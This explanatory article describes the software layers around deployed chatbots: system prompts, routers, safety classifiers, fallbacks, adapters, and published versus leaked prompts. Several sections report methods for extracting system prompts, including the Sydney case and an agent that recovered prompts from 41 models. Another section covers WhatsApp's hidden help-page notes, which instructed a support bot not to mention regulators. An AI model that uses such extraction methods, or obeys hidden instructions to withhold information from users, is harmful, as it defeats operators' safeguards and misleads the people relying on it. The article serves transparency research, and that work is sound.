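# System prompts, safety classifiers and scaffolding: the hidden layers of deployed AI products

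## What stands between a user and the model's weights

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model with a good deal of software around it. The model comes down to its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets during training and then mostly leaves alone until the next release. The software around them writes standing instructions for the model, looks things up, picks which of several models will answer, screens requests and answers for dangerous material and runs whatever tools the model calls. Everything in a deployed AI product other than the weights belongs to its product layers, and most users never see them. (Engineers also speak of the "hidden layers" of a neural network. Those are stages of computation inside the model, and a different subject.)

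Developers themselves distinguish the model from the product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document covers "the model, not the entire product", and memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement also matter. Someone who obtained the weights behind ChatGPT would therefore have one component of the product. To judge how much they could learn from the weights, it helps to know what the other components do and in what order.

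### One message, from the keyboard to the screen

When someone asks a chatbot app to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon for next weekend, the app adds other text to the request before sending it to the model. All the text the model receives before it answers is called the context, and the user's sentence is often a small part of it.

The top layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) describes it as the text that fixes an assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behaviour. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps place one at the start of every conversation, according to *System prompts*, a page published by Claude's developer, Anthropic. An earlier version of that page, from March 2026, gives the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. The weights don't contain the current date,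 so the model needs a line like this to work out which weekend a user means by "next weekend".

The app then adds other text. This may include memory (notes saved from the user's earlier chats), the conversation so far, and retrieved text (documents or search results that the product inserts). It also includes descriptions of the tools the model may call, which take up a surprising amount of room. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the words of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and put roughly 58% under tools and protocol and about 5% under safety policy. Their automatic sorter got only 35 of 48 sampled passages right, so the figures are rough, but the gap is probably too wide for sorting errors to explain.

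In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) lists the roles that a piece of context can have, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. This ranking is only as reliable as the model's training, because system and user messages both reach the model as text and it has to learn to favour one over the other.

Next, a model has to be chosen to receive the context. Sometimes the user chooses it from a menu, and sometimes software called a router chooses one for each message. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was several models, some weaker and cheaper than others, with a router choosing among them, though many users thought it was a single model. The following month, OpenAI also began testing a rule that moved emotional or sensitive messages to a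 different model. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, so a user who didn't think to ask might not find out.

A safety classifier, which runs at around the same point, is a separate automated check on requests, answers or the model's internal state that can block or redirect a message. Classifiers run on every user request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. So the Lisbon request could in principle be flagged because of a web page the user never opened. A flagged request may go to a fallback model, which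 is usually less capable. In Anthropic's apps, the user then sees a notice, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

If the request passes, the model can answer immediately, but for a hotel search it will more likely call a tool. The tool call is only text, a request in an agreed format to run a search. The code around the model that acts on such requests is called the scaffolding, or harness. Bolin describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds in a single turn.

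Each model has a maximum context length. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so the user can't read part of what the model is working from, even though the rest of the harness is open source.

Finally, a check can stop an answer that has already begun. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, covers refusals that arrive before any output or partway through. If the programmer has set up a fallback and the answer is streaming to the screen as the model produces it, a second model continues from where the first stopped, so a single reply can contain text from two different sets of weights. The programmer receives data marking where the second model takes over, but the person reading the reply sees this only if the app is built to show it.

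### Who can change each part, and how quickly

The weights are the slowest component to change and one of the few with a public name.

| Part | Who can change it | How fast | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by further training | Usually weeks or months | A model name, as a rule |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the app | As fast as someone can edit text | Usually nothing, though some developers publish a version |
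| Memory and custom instructions | The user, and the app as it saves notes | Between messages | Often a list in the settings |
| Retrieved text | The search system, and anyone who writes a page it finds | With every message | Perhaps links, seldom the inserted text itself |
| Router | Whoever runs the app; the user in part, through a menu | Its choice, per message; its rules, within days | A label, or an answer if the user asks |
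| Safety classifier and fallback | Mostly the model's developer | Days | A notice, if the app shows one |
| Scaffolding | Whoever builds the app | With any software update | Some of the tool steps |
| Adapter or steering vector (below) | Whoever runs the weights | From one request to the next | Nothing, unless the operator discloses it |

Developers rely on the prompt partly because they can change it quickly. The writer Drew Breunig compared leaked prompts from two successive Claude models in 2025 and found what he took to be hotfixes. The Claude 3.7 prompt told the model to count letters one at a time, to correct a well-known weakness. The Claude 4 prompt dropped that instruction, and the new model counted correctly without it, presumably because Anthropic had moved the fix into training. The new prompt also told Claude not to open with flattery. Breunig guesses that Anthropic added this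 in response to an embarrassment at OpenAI that came too late to address in training. If he is right, a behavior can come from the prompt in one release and from the weights in the next, and users would notice no difference.

Routers change nearly as fast. Goldman reported that within about a week of the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had restored an older model for pro users and announced that it had fixed faulty routing. Earlier in 2026, ChatGPT could still pass a hard question to a slower "Thinking" model when a user chose the quick "Instant" setting, and OpenAI warned that the visible trace of this might not appear when the reasoning was brief. By October, Plus and Pro subscribers set the level of thinking themselves. In mid-October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still included the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety," but OpenAI had removed it by 31 October.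 An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI changed the routing or only edited the text.

A company's own pages also sometimes conflict about which weights are in use. At the end of October, that help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users, while the 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described them as moving to GPT-6 Luna. A slow rollout might explain the mismatch, but a free user who read both pages would still have been unsure which model was answering.

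Classifiers can also differ by host. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 in its own apps and on its own platform. The versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were due to get the update later, so until then their customers still had the older classifier.

### The app, the API and somebody else's product

Programmers can reach the same models through an API, an interface for sending requests from their own code. This removes some layers. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API, and a flagged API request gets a refusal unless the programmer has opted into a fallback.

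Companies also add text to requests sent through the API, though for many purposes it is close enough to the bare model. When a request includes tools, Anthropic's API combines the tool definitions, their settings and the programmer's own instructions into what *Define tools* calls "a special system prompt". At OpenAI, Bolin writes, a programmer supplies tools and instructions but never specifies the final prompt word for word. OpenAI's server decides the order and alone controls the system message, which has the highest rank. Once a conversation on Anthropic's API has fallen back to a substitute model, later requests that allow fallback can also go straight to the substitute for about an hour, without the requested model running at all. The response names the model that answered, but an experimenter who doesn't check it could measure the wrong model.

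A third company may then build a product on the API and offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes operators, who build on the API and typically write the system prompt, from users, who type into the finished product. Under the constitution, Claude should assume by default that users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. In one example, an airline's system prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." Anthropic wants Claude to comply, because the airline presumably has a business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. If a customer asks about the weather, Claude should say it can't discuss the subject, which reveals that a restriction exists but not its wording or purpose.

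Operators can narrow what Claude does, give it a persona or loosen some defaults within Anthropic's policies, but Anthropic wants Claude to refuse certain instructions regardless of the reason given. The airline's customer is therefore behind both the airline's prompt and documents and Anthropic's training and classifiers. By contrast, someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain, and runs it at home has only the layers they added or accepted with the software they chose.

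### A notation for the parts

A few letters make it easier to say which part has changed. Let *m* be the user's message and *s* everything else that the product has on hand, from the system prompt to the search results. The product's assembly step *A* turns these into a context *c*. The weights, *W*, fix a function *f*, which takes a context and gives a probability for each possible answer. (Strictly, the model gives probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the product repeats the step until the answer is complete.) The product draws an answer *y* from those probabilities. Last comes a gate, *G*, which can let the answer through, cut it short or replace it:

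*c* = *A*(*m*, *s*),  *y* drawn from *f*(*c*),  what the user sees = *G*(*c*, *y*)

A check that runs before the model answers is the same gate with *y* still empty. If a product has several models, the router chooses which *f* to use. In an agent, the whole line runs in a loop because each tool result goes back into *s*. The weights *W* determine *f* but no other part of the line.

The product draws *y* at random from the probabilities, so the same context can produce two different answers even when no layer has changed. One odd reply is therefore weak evidence that a company has altered something, and showing a shift requires repeated trials.

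Suppose a company runs a general assistant, and a user asks which cleaning products they should never mix. The assistant warns against mixing bleach with ammonia or vinegar and explains the gases they produce. The company then supplies the same model to a supermarket, whose system prompt says to give no safety advice and refer customers to the label. Asked the same question, the supermarket's assistant politely suggests reading the packaging and offers to help find a cleaner. *W* and *f* are the same, but *s* has changed, so the model received a different context. The company also installs a stricter chemistry classifier in the general assistant. When a user asks the question there again, the reply gets as far as "Never combine bleach with" before a notice replaces it. Only *G* has changed since the first time the question was asked there; *c* is the same, and the model may well have been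 producing the same answer.

Someone with a copy of *W* could reproduce the first answer and, given the supermarket's prompt, the supermarket's answer too. No input to *f* would produce the truncated reply.

Anthropic has sold a real pair of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it describes as "the same underlying model". It offers Mythos 5 in limited release without the safety classifiers it built into Fable 5. In the notation, the two share *f* and differ in *G*.

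### Changing the function while the weights stay put

An operator can also change *f* itself without altering the stored weights. Most of the weights are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. As the model processes a text, it multiplies its activations (the intermediate values of the computation) by one matrix after another.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software uses alongside the originals. In the commonest kind, the software leaves a matrix *M* as it is and computes with *M* + *PQ*, where *P* and *Q* are two thin matrices that someone has trained for the purpose. If *M* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *P* and *Q*, at 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Detach them and the original function returns. (An operator can also merge an adapter into the weights permanently, in which case the stored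 file does change.)

A steering vector changes the model's activations. Typically, an engineer records the activations at one stage of the model while it processes texts that show some trait, does the same for texts that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector, *v*. The software then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at that stage and continues the computation from *h* + *kv*. This shifts answers towards the trait, or away from it when *k* is negative. With either an adapter or a steering vector, the model computes a different function, *f*′, from the same context, but the original weight file keeps the same checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. From the outside, the supermarket's refusal to give safety advice could equally have come from an adapter or a prompt.

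When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that it would use these methods to limit the model's effectiveness on requests for help with building frontier language models. The model's system card, which reports its tests and safeguards, lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)" (quoted in Willison, 2026). PEFT is the family of methods that produces adapters. Anthropic would not switch these requests to another model or notify the user. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

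In the notation, prompt modification changes *c* and the other two methods replace *f* with *f*′. An affected user would have seen the name Fable 5 on the screen, which was correct because the stored weights were Fable 5's. Someone with a copy of those weights could have run them for months without encountering the weakened version. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised a day after the release and promised to make the safeguards visible. Anthropic's help page now lists this kind of request among those that fall back to another model with an on-screen notice.

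## System prompts that developers publish

Researchers learned of the hidden limits on Fable 5 because Anthropic had described them in its system card. Much of what the public knows about product layers starts with a document the developer chose to release. The system prompt is the easiest layer to release because it is ordinary text, but few developers publish the one behind their chatbot.

### How publication began

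Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly explained Claude's system prompt in March 2024. In late August, the company added a page of prompts to its documentation. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the page covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each prompt dated 12 July 2024. VentureBeat reported that Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised to "log changes we make to the default system prompts" for the web and mobile apps.

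Those first prompts included rules that users would have struggled to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt told it to behave as if it were face-blind and never identify anyone in a photograph by their features. Willison wondered whether the same model might recognise faces better through the API, where the prompt doesn't apply. Without the published text, a user who saw the app fail to recognise a famous face would probably have attributed the failure to the model rather than the prompt.

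### Policies and running text

In April 2026 Anthropic was still the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat product, as Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a public repository of prompts for its chatbot Grok, but it has left out some text that it was using.)

Developers are more open about their coding tools, often because the tool is open source and the prompt comes with the code. Examples in Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* include Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's Codex. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid any talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless it is clearly relevant.

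OpenAI is less forthcoming about its other products. When it launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it announced that the feature ran on custom system instructions and described their aims, but Willison had to ask the model for the instructions to read them. The next month he sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and got the right date back, so OpenAI must have been adding text to the prompt. He asked for official documentation of that text.

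OpenAI publishes a policy for ChatGPT called the Model Spec. OpenAI implements it largely through training, so the policy's text need not appear in any conversation. A system prompt, by contrast, is in the model's context and can change the answer immediately.

A model can therefore follow a policy without a prompt, and a product can run on rules that no policy mentions, such as the goblin rule, which nobody could have worked out from general principles. A policy gives readers a standard for calling an answer a mistake, whereas the goblin rule has no stated reason. Someone who had a model's weights could use a published prompt to reproduce part of the product, but a policy would only help them judge the answers.

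### How companies score on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more than prompts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

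Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. The drop is too large to ignore, but it doesn't mean that a typical company withdrew a third of what it used to disclose.

For deployed products, the 2025 edition added indicators about usage data and monitoring, and Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects. But the Index scores each company on one flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Grok 3 for xAI. The Index does not score ChatGPT, which has a router and several models,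 and OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to newer models.

The scores are also a poor guide to whether users can read a prompt. xAI tied for last despite its public repository. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own transparency reports. The Index team had to write Anthropic's, although Anthropic publishes more of its chat prompts than any of those seven.

### Inside a published prompt

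One of the most recent system prompts Anthropic has published is for Claude Opus 5, dated 9 November 2026. The Indonesian edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes it in English, along with versions from July and October. The July version has 3,227 words, according to Copes, *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, and is shorter than the prompts for Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

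The prompt starts with facts missing from the model's training. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends at the end of May 2026, before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July. The prompt gives these dates and instructs Claude to confirm them matter-of-factly. It also lists Anthropic's current products and instructs Claude to say it doesn't know about prices or message limits and to send people to the support site.

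The prompt then includes a notice that the user may have chosen Fable but been switched to Opus 5 by a safeguard, along with a passage from Anthropic's blog for Claude to use if the user is confused. According to the passage, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The passage also calls Opus 5 Anthropic's next-most-capable model, although the product list earlier in the prompt includes Opus 5.5. The prompt itself could therefore lead Claude to give an outdated answer to a user who asks about the switch.

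Under the rules on refusals, Claude should help by default and decline only when it sees a concrete risk of serious harm, not when a request is merely edgy or uncomfortable. The strictest exceptions concern children. After one refusal on those grounds, Claude must treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. For weapons, it should consider the conversation as a whole, so a series of small, innocent-looking steps can still end in a refusal. It won't write malicious code, even for teaching, and may explain that claude.ai doesn't permit this. That wording ties the rule to the app, so the same refusal through the API would have another cause.

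Other parts deal with advice. On financial and legal questions, Claude gives the facts a person needs and avoids confident recommendations. If a parent asks how much over-the-counter medicine to give a child, Claude asks for the child's age and weight when it has neither, then looks up the product's label. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. When someone is in distress, it should put their wellbeing ahead of doing the task as asked. It doesn't diagnose, and it gives no calorie targets or meal plans to a person who shows signs of disordered eating.

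The long political rules allow Claude to argue for almost any position, as long as it presents the case as the one defenders would make and ends with the opposing view. It doesn't have to share its own opinions on contested subjects. It can help someone decide how to vote, and can even name a candidate who matches their views, but it won't name a party or fill out the ballot.

Much of the rest is about Claude's manner. Claude should be warm and brief, ask at most one question per reply, and own up to mistakes without grovelling. It should avoid the word "genuinely" and asides between em-dashes.

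A short part of the prompt covers the reminders and warnings that Anthropic may add to a conversation when a safety classifier fires. It lists six, including "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", but explains only the one for long conversations. It leaves out the wording of all six, so the published prompt doesn't show what text Claude receives. Since users can type fake reminders, Claude should be suspicious of any that urge it to act against its values.

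A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but there is some evidence that these rules work. In its safety results for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the system prompt's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, compared with the API with no system prompt.

### What changes from one version to the next

In 2025 Anthropic marked changes between versions of its published system prompts in bold, but Willison wanted something easier to search. For *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), he had Claude's coding agent split the published page into one file per model and load the files into Git, which programmers use to track edits. Anyone can see which lines Anthropic added or removed, and when. In September he rebuilt the archive to update daily. A GPT model writes the archive's summaries because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

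Some of the edits are easy to explain. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data was recent enough to include it.

Other deletions are harder to interpret. The Opus 4.7 prompt also dropped the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. But the ban is back in the July prompt for Opus 5 and the September prompt for Fable 5.1. The habit may have returned with the newer models, or it may never have gone away. Either way, a deleted line is weak evidence that the model itself changed. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, had stronger evidence for the letter-counting instruction because he also tested the new model.

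The largest change of the year came with Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, mainly reports a new block of copyright rules. Claude may not reproduce any part of a song, poem or book, even a chorus, and it must refuse a user who pastes in lyrics one line at a time and claims to have written them. Songs and poems from before 1929 are exempt. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, because news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic had broken only days earlier. Readers can draw such inferences when prompts are dated, though the dates can't confirm the motive.

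The rules for Fable 5.1 also cover pictures that Claude draws with code. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German edition of the documentation, includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it offered the axolotl in nearly the same words.

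This check is useful because a model with no access to the example would be very unlikely to come up with a skateboarding axolotl, so the passage was almost certainly in the context (or, less likely, in the training data). Readers can test other distinctive passages in the same way. The test can show that a published line is in use, but not that Anthropic added nothing else.

Published rules also differ between models in the same app. The November prompt for Opus 5 has no rule about lyrics. Anthropic may cover lyrics for that model through training or through the unexplained "ip_reminder", but a user who switched models mid-conversation could not easily find out.

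Even small edits to a published prompt can be hard to interpret. By 30 October, Anthropic had added the rules on children's medicine and the advice on plain writing to the Opus 5 prompt. The text on helping with voting decisions first appears in the version dated 9 November, six days after the US midterm elections. Either Anthropic wrote it too late for those elections, or the text went live on a different date from the one on the page.

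In October, the prompt listed three areas where Fable had extra safeguards: biology, cybersecurity, and research and development on language models. By November, when Fable 5.2 had replaced 5.1, the prompt no longer listed the third, the area in which Anthropic had planned its covert limits on Fable 5. The company may have dropped the safeguard, or it may only have shortened the sentence.

### The versions Anthropic keeps back

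In an earlier notice, Anthropic said its apps used "a system prompt", which most readers would have taken to mean one text for everybody. By late 2026, the company had clarified that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search on, use versions it doesn't publish.

This is a large exception. The request for a hotel in Lisbon needs a web search, so it would run on an unpublished prompt. The published prompt includes rules on medicine that apply "if web search is available", which would be pointless in a prompt written only for chats without it, so Anthropic presumably reuses passages across versions. If so, the published prompt is a fair guide to much of the unpublished wording, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. Albert promised in 2024 to log changes to the default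 prompts, and a version that runs only in some chats without search is a narrow reading of "default".

The gap can also mislead people who compare versions. Fable 5's prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. That passage is gone from Fable 5.1's prompt, and the automatic summary in Willison's archive recorded it as replaced. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending chats, its reply described detailed rules, including several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. The reply attributed these rules to separate blocks of text that the app adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own context is not proof, but given this level of detail, the rule had probably been moved to those blocks rather than deleted.

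This archive doesn't include the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work. The published chat prompts also omit the tool descriptions, which Willison says are arguably more important than the prompts for anyone who wants to get the most from the app. In April he asked Claude to list its tools with their exact descriptions, and it listed 23, including web search and a recipe display.

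## Leaked system prompts and what they add

Many hidden instructions become public because someone gets a model to recite its own context. Willison, for example, obtained Claude's tool descriptions by asking Claude for them. Other instructions are in code that a company sends to its users, and anyone who opens the file can read them. Occasionally a company publishes internal text by accident. Instructions recited by a model are less reliable than a file from the company's own server, because the model can garble them or make some up, while the file is at least the company's text.

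### Models that recite their instructions

The best-known early case is Bing Chat, the search chatbot Microsoft launched in February 2023. Within days, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to recite a list of rules that included its internal name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose that name. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, separately obtained a nearly identical list, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. Developers have not confirmed most of the prompts that users have extracted since then.

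*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tries to recover other models' system prompts through conversation alone. In January 2026, the researchers ran it on 41 models: 12 closed, 23 open-weight and 6 fine-tuned by hobbyists. They accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes API requests to many companies' models. They report that the agent succeeded with all 41 and needed only a single request for 33 of them.

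Zheng and colleagues counted a prompt as successfully recovered when a model's answers had an average similarity to one another of 0.7 or more, with 1 for identical texts. To score similarity, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The score measures whether the answers agree, but they acknowledge that it doesn't measure accuracy for models with no public prompt to compare.

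By their own, more modest grading of the recovered texts, only Grok (2% of the models) produced actual prompt text. Another 29% gave detailed rules and priorities, and 68% gave little more than a name and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

Because the requests went through an API, many in the 68% may have had no system prompt to recite. A model with an almost empty context can still describe the kind of assistant it was trained to be. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training data that contained other models' output. If that plausible explanation is right, a model can learn a false description of itself in training and repeat it consistently.

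The results are more reliable where the team had another copy of the prompt to compare. The recited prompt for a version of Grok scored 0.89 for similarity with the one xAI had published. Claude Code recited its 6,973-token main prompt on request. The recited prompt for one of its helper agents, which explores files, scored 0.94 against a version that Piebald AI had recovered from the software package users install. The wording differed, but both versions banned the helper from creating, changing or deleting files. A recited prompt can therefore be good evidence that a rule exists even when it is poor evidence of how the company worded it. For two open-source coding tools, whose prompts are public, the scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex.

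Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helps only a little. In a test of four models with known prompts, the versions the models recited scored 0.72 on average when compared with the originals. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the score to 0.68, and a long briefing on known extraction methods lowered it to 0.59.

### What 407 prompts contain

Volunteers gather extracted prompts in public collections. Patsakis and colleagues merged four of these collections in June and July 2026 to get 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic had published 31 of them itself, but the researchers couldn't verify the other 376.

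The collections also cover products other than chatbots. They include 108 prompts for coding agents, with more than 80% of the words devoted to tools and protocol, and a 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork, one of the products missing from Willison's archive of official prompts.

The rough split between tools (58% of words) and safety policy (5%) comes from a simple program that assigns each paragraph to one category based on its keywords. In a test with six paragraphs from each category, it labelled 73% correctly, as judged by another program. Four of the six labels were right in each of the tools and safety categories. If a third of the words in each of those two categories were misfiled, and all the misfiled tool text was really about safety, tools would still have about 39% of the words and safety about 23%. However, six paragraphs per category are too few to rule out a larger error.

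The most useful part of the study compares official and leaked prompts for the same five Claude models.

| Model | Words in published prompt | Words in leaked prompt | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
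| Mean | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published text on average and 8.9% of the leaked text. Tools and protocol go the other way, from 17.1% to 57.2%. A reader might conclude that Anthropic publishes the safety rules and plays them down in the real product, but the percentages obscure the amounts. Multiplied out, they give roughly 1,100 words on safety in a typical published prompt and 1,800 in its leaked counterpart. The leaked prompts contain more about safety, diluted by some 11,000 extra words about tools. The additional safety text may be rules that Anthropic doesn't publish, or it may be tool instructions that the program misfiled. (Patsakis and colleagues describe the whole difference of about 17,000 words as tool and protocol material, which is more than their own percentages support.)

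The last column of the table shows containment, the share of five-word runs in the published prompt that appear word for word in the leaked one. The test is strict because changing one word can break five runs. For Opus 4.8, the missing 6% is about 200 runs, which could mean 40 scattered one-word edits or a single missing passage of around 200 words.

Sonnet 4.6 is the outlier at 38%, and Patsakis and colleagues don't explain why. They write that they flag this pair instead of averaging it in, but their mean of 76% includes it. The other four pairs average 86%. The leak may have come from a version that Anthropic doesn't publish, such as one for chats with web search turned on. It could equally be a loose reconstruction or a capture from a different date.

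The researchers conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file, the list of settings a program reads when it starts, than to a statement of values. Their count of forceful instructions supports this. Of 4,725 lines with markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 were about using tools and 56 were about safety or harmful content. Some companies also seem to reuse prompts the way programmers reuse code. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt for an open-source assistant called Cline, and the sentence that introduces the assistant is identical except for the name.

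The word counts are convincing evidence of what most of the text is for, but less convincing evidence of which parts matter, because they measure only length. Patsakis and colleagues accept that a single sentence can be decisive. A developer can also train its values into the model rather than state them in the prompt, as OpenAI does with much of the Model Spec. A prompt full of tool instructions is therefore weak evidence that its developer cares little about safety.

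### Notes to a chatbot in WhatsApp's help pages

An instruction that made news in October 2026 was hidden from visitors in the code of WhatsApp's help page on deleting an account. It read, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media posts, noticed the text on 8 October. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as a note that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

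WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone, with a working number. The hidden note covered users who had lost the phone or the number. It instructed the support bot to explain that WhatsApp would remove the account automatically, either 30 days after deactivation or after 120 days without use (365 in the United States). It also forbade the bot to mention regulators, or to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone.

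The page on reporting and blocking had a longer note for when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The bot was not to quote WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to direct users to a qualified legal professional.

WIRED reported the findings on 19 October, the day Saltman published them. WhatsApp told the magazine that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them visible. Its spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted its bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp, and not legal advice. This explains most of the note about lawyers, since few companies would want a chatbot to argue about their liability. It justifies the note about regulators less well. As KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte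 Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) points out, telling people that a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy names the Irish Data Protection Commission and explains the right to complain.

It is unknown whether the bot obeyed. According to KIberblick, Redact did not test the bot's behaviour and found no similar notes on 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages.

The notes' location may matter more than their content. Redact found them in individual help articles, near an element labelled HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude (LLM stands for large language model), according to *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026). The bot presumably received each note as retrieved text, along with the article, when a user's question called for that article. If so, publishing the bot's entire system prompt would not have revealed the rule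 about regulators, and neither would a copy of the model's weights. A tester would have had to ask about something like a lost phone to bring the rule into the bot's context.

Redact reported that the server sent the hidden blocks of code to Google's and Bing's web crawlers as well as to WhatsApp's bot, so other companies' AI systems may have read instructions that WhatsApp wrote for its own.

### The source code of Claude Code

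Anthropic's leak on 31 March 2026 was much larger. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that the company had published the full source code of Claude Code with version 2.1.88, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Companies usually compress a program's code before they ship it, which makes it hard to read. Anthropic had left in a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original to help programmers trace errors. The Hacker News (2026) put the contents at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, and copies spread within hours.

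Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging, and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. The later leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, so outsiders could read the scaffolding but not run the model inside it, the opposite of having only the weights.

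Piebald AI could recover the prompts from the ordinary package, so they were never well hidden. The source code also revealed the software around them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines a circulated copy of that code along with the code of ten other agents. It reports that Claude Code has no single system prompt and that the harness assembles one from 12 to 15 named sections. The sections that are the same for every user come first, so that Anthropic's servers can cache the processing of that part and reuse it across sessions. The session-specific sections follow.

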